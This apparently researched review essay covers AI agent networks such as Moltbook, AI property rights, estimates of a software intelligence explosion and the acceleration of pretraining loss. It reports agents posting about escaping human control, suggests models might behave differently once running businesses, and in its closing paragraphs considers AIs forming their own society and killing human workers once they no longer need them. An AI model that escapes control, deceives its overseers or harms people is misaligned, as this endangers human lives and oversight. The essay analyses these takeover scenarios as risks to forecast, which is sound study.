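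The largest gathering of AIs so far produced little that resembled a society. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had about 1.5 million registered accounts. Some agents posted about founding religions or escaping human control, which alarmed many readers. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents hardly changed in response to one another and that none had lasting influence. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned the accounts, an average of 88 each, so it was often unclear whether a post was the agent's idea or its owner's.

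Owners are the main reason AIs don't form a separate society now. Companies decide what their models learn, where they run and when to replace them, which is often within a year. Most agents work for a paying customer who can close the account. Rival companies want their models to serve different customers. AIs that belong to competing owners and rarely last long enough to remember one another would find it difficult to develop their own laws.

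Property rights could weaken these ties by giving agents lasting memories and their own money, which would make them easier for other agents to recognise and trust. Assadi sees no sign of a hostile AI culture and writes in *The case for AI property rights* that most leading models' values seem closer to his own than the average person's do. But models that share someone's values in conversation might act differently once they controlled a business, and the evidence from Andon Labs suggests some would.

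### How a software explosion would work

Assadi's hopes for shared law depend on gradual progress, which a software intelligence explosion would rule out. Whether AIs could improve their own software that fast depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double the total effort they have put into improving it. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but the AIs now work four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If one doubling of effort takes eight months, the next takes four months and the one after that takes two.

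If *r* is 0.5, doubling the total effort makes the AIs only 1.4 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. It accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and even then the explosion would stop when the software approached the limits of its chips.

Nobody has measured *r* well. Assadi thinks the most reliable estimate comes from the chess program Stockfish, whose contributors left detailed records, and it is also the lowest. Estimates for crop research are usually below 1, while those for computer chips run from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI.

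But researchers made that progress while getting many more chips and much more data. In an explosion, the number of chips would hardly change and AIs would have to produce their own data. Without outside data, an AI can discover new facts about chess but not about geography. For this reason, Assadi puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%. His reasoning is sound, but the figure is a judgement because he doesn't calculate how much *r* would fall.

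Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers one part of the problem, that some new methods work well only in very large training runs. A method a company invents now may seem more valuable than it is because the company later uses it with far more computing power. Davidson agrees that this makes estimates of *r* too high, but thinks the error is small.

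In Davidson's invented example, a company calculates in the usual way that a year's research made training about 3.3 times as efficient. The gain would be 2.5 times if computing power were held fixed. That correction would reduce an estimate of *r* by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. If *r* is close to 1, even a small error could change whether it is above or below 1, so Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

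### Whether progress is speeding up

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. This is measured by loss, where lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the research organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

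This could be an early sign that AIs are speeding up AI research, but *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers another explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had built up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out a pattern that fits this explanation. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped sharply. A company that is catching up can progress very fast for a while without being able to sustain that pace.

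Loss also doesn't account for the training that teaches models to solve problems and use tools. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he publishes Anthropic's figures. He still considers loss useful, and warns that companies must not let AIs improve themselves without human oversight.

Broader measures give mixed evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributes it to models trained to reason at length before answering. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indices of AI ability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

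In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist considers each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models, the speedups can be explained without assuming that AI progress is accelerating itself. A software explosion should make the same company speed up repeatedly.

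METR (2026) cites surveys in which researchers estimated that AI made them about two or four times as productive, but urges great caution about such figures. If the higher figure is right, AI could already be contributing a lot to progress. Even then, *r* might not be above 1, because the returns to the extra work might be shrinking.

### If software gets ahead of robots

The evidence on robots, repairs and ownership suggests gradual integration, while the rapid gains in remote work and pretraining make a sudden leap in software more plausible. Both could happen if AIs became far better than people at science and planning but still couldn't do physical repairs, such as replacing a worn-out pump.

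Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a period in which AIs direct large numbers of human workers, because this requires smarter AIs but not better robots. People would have jobs, perhaps well-paid ones, but would make few of the important decisions. A separate society could begin to form during this period, with AIs settling most questions among themselves and people carrying out their decisions.

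How long the period lasts depends partly on how quickly companies adopt new machines. Cotra doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary skills, because chip makers and AI companies would gain so much from it. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest, perhaps for decades. He points out that this remaining work is scattered across the world, so an AI economy that needed metal from a mine in Chile would need someone there to deal with jammed machinery.

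Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AIs are self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work and it is unclear how replaceable the last human workers are. AIs that overestimated their independence could kill people they still needed and then break down themselves. Cautious AIs would wait until they were sure, which would give people more time. But people would find it equally hard to tell when their work had stopped protecting them.
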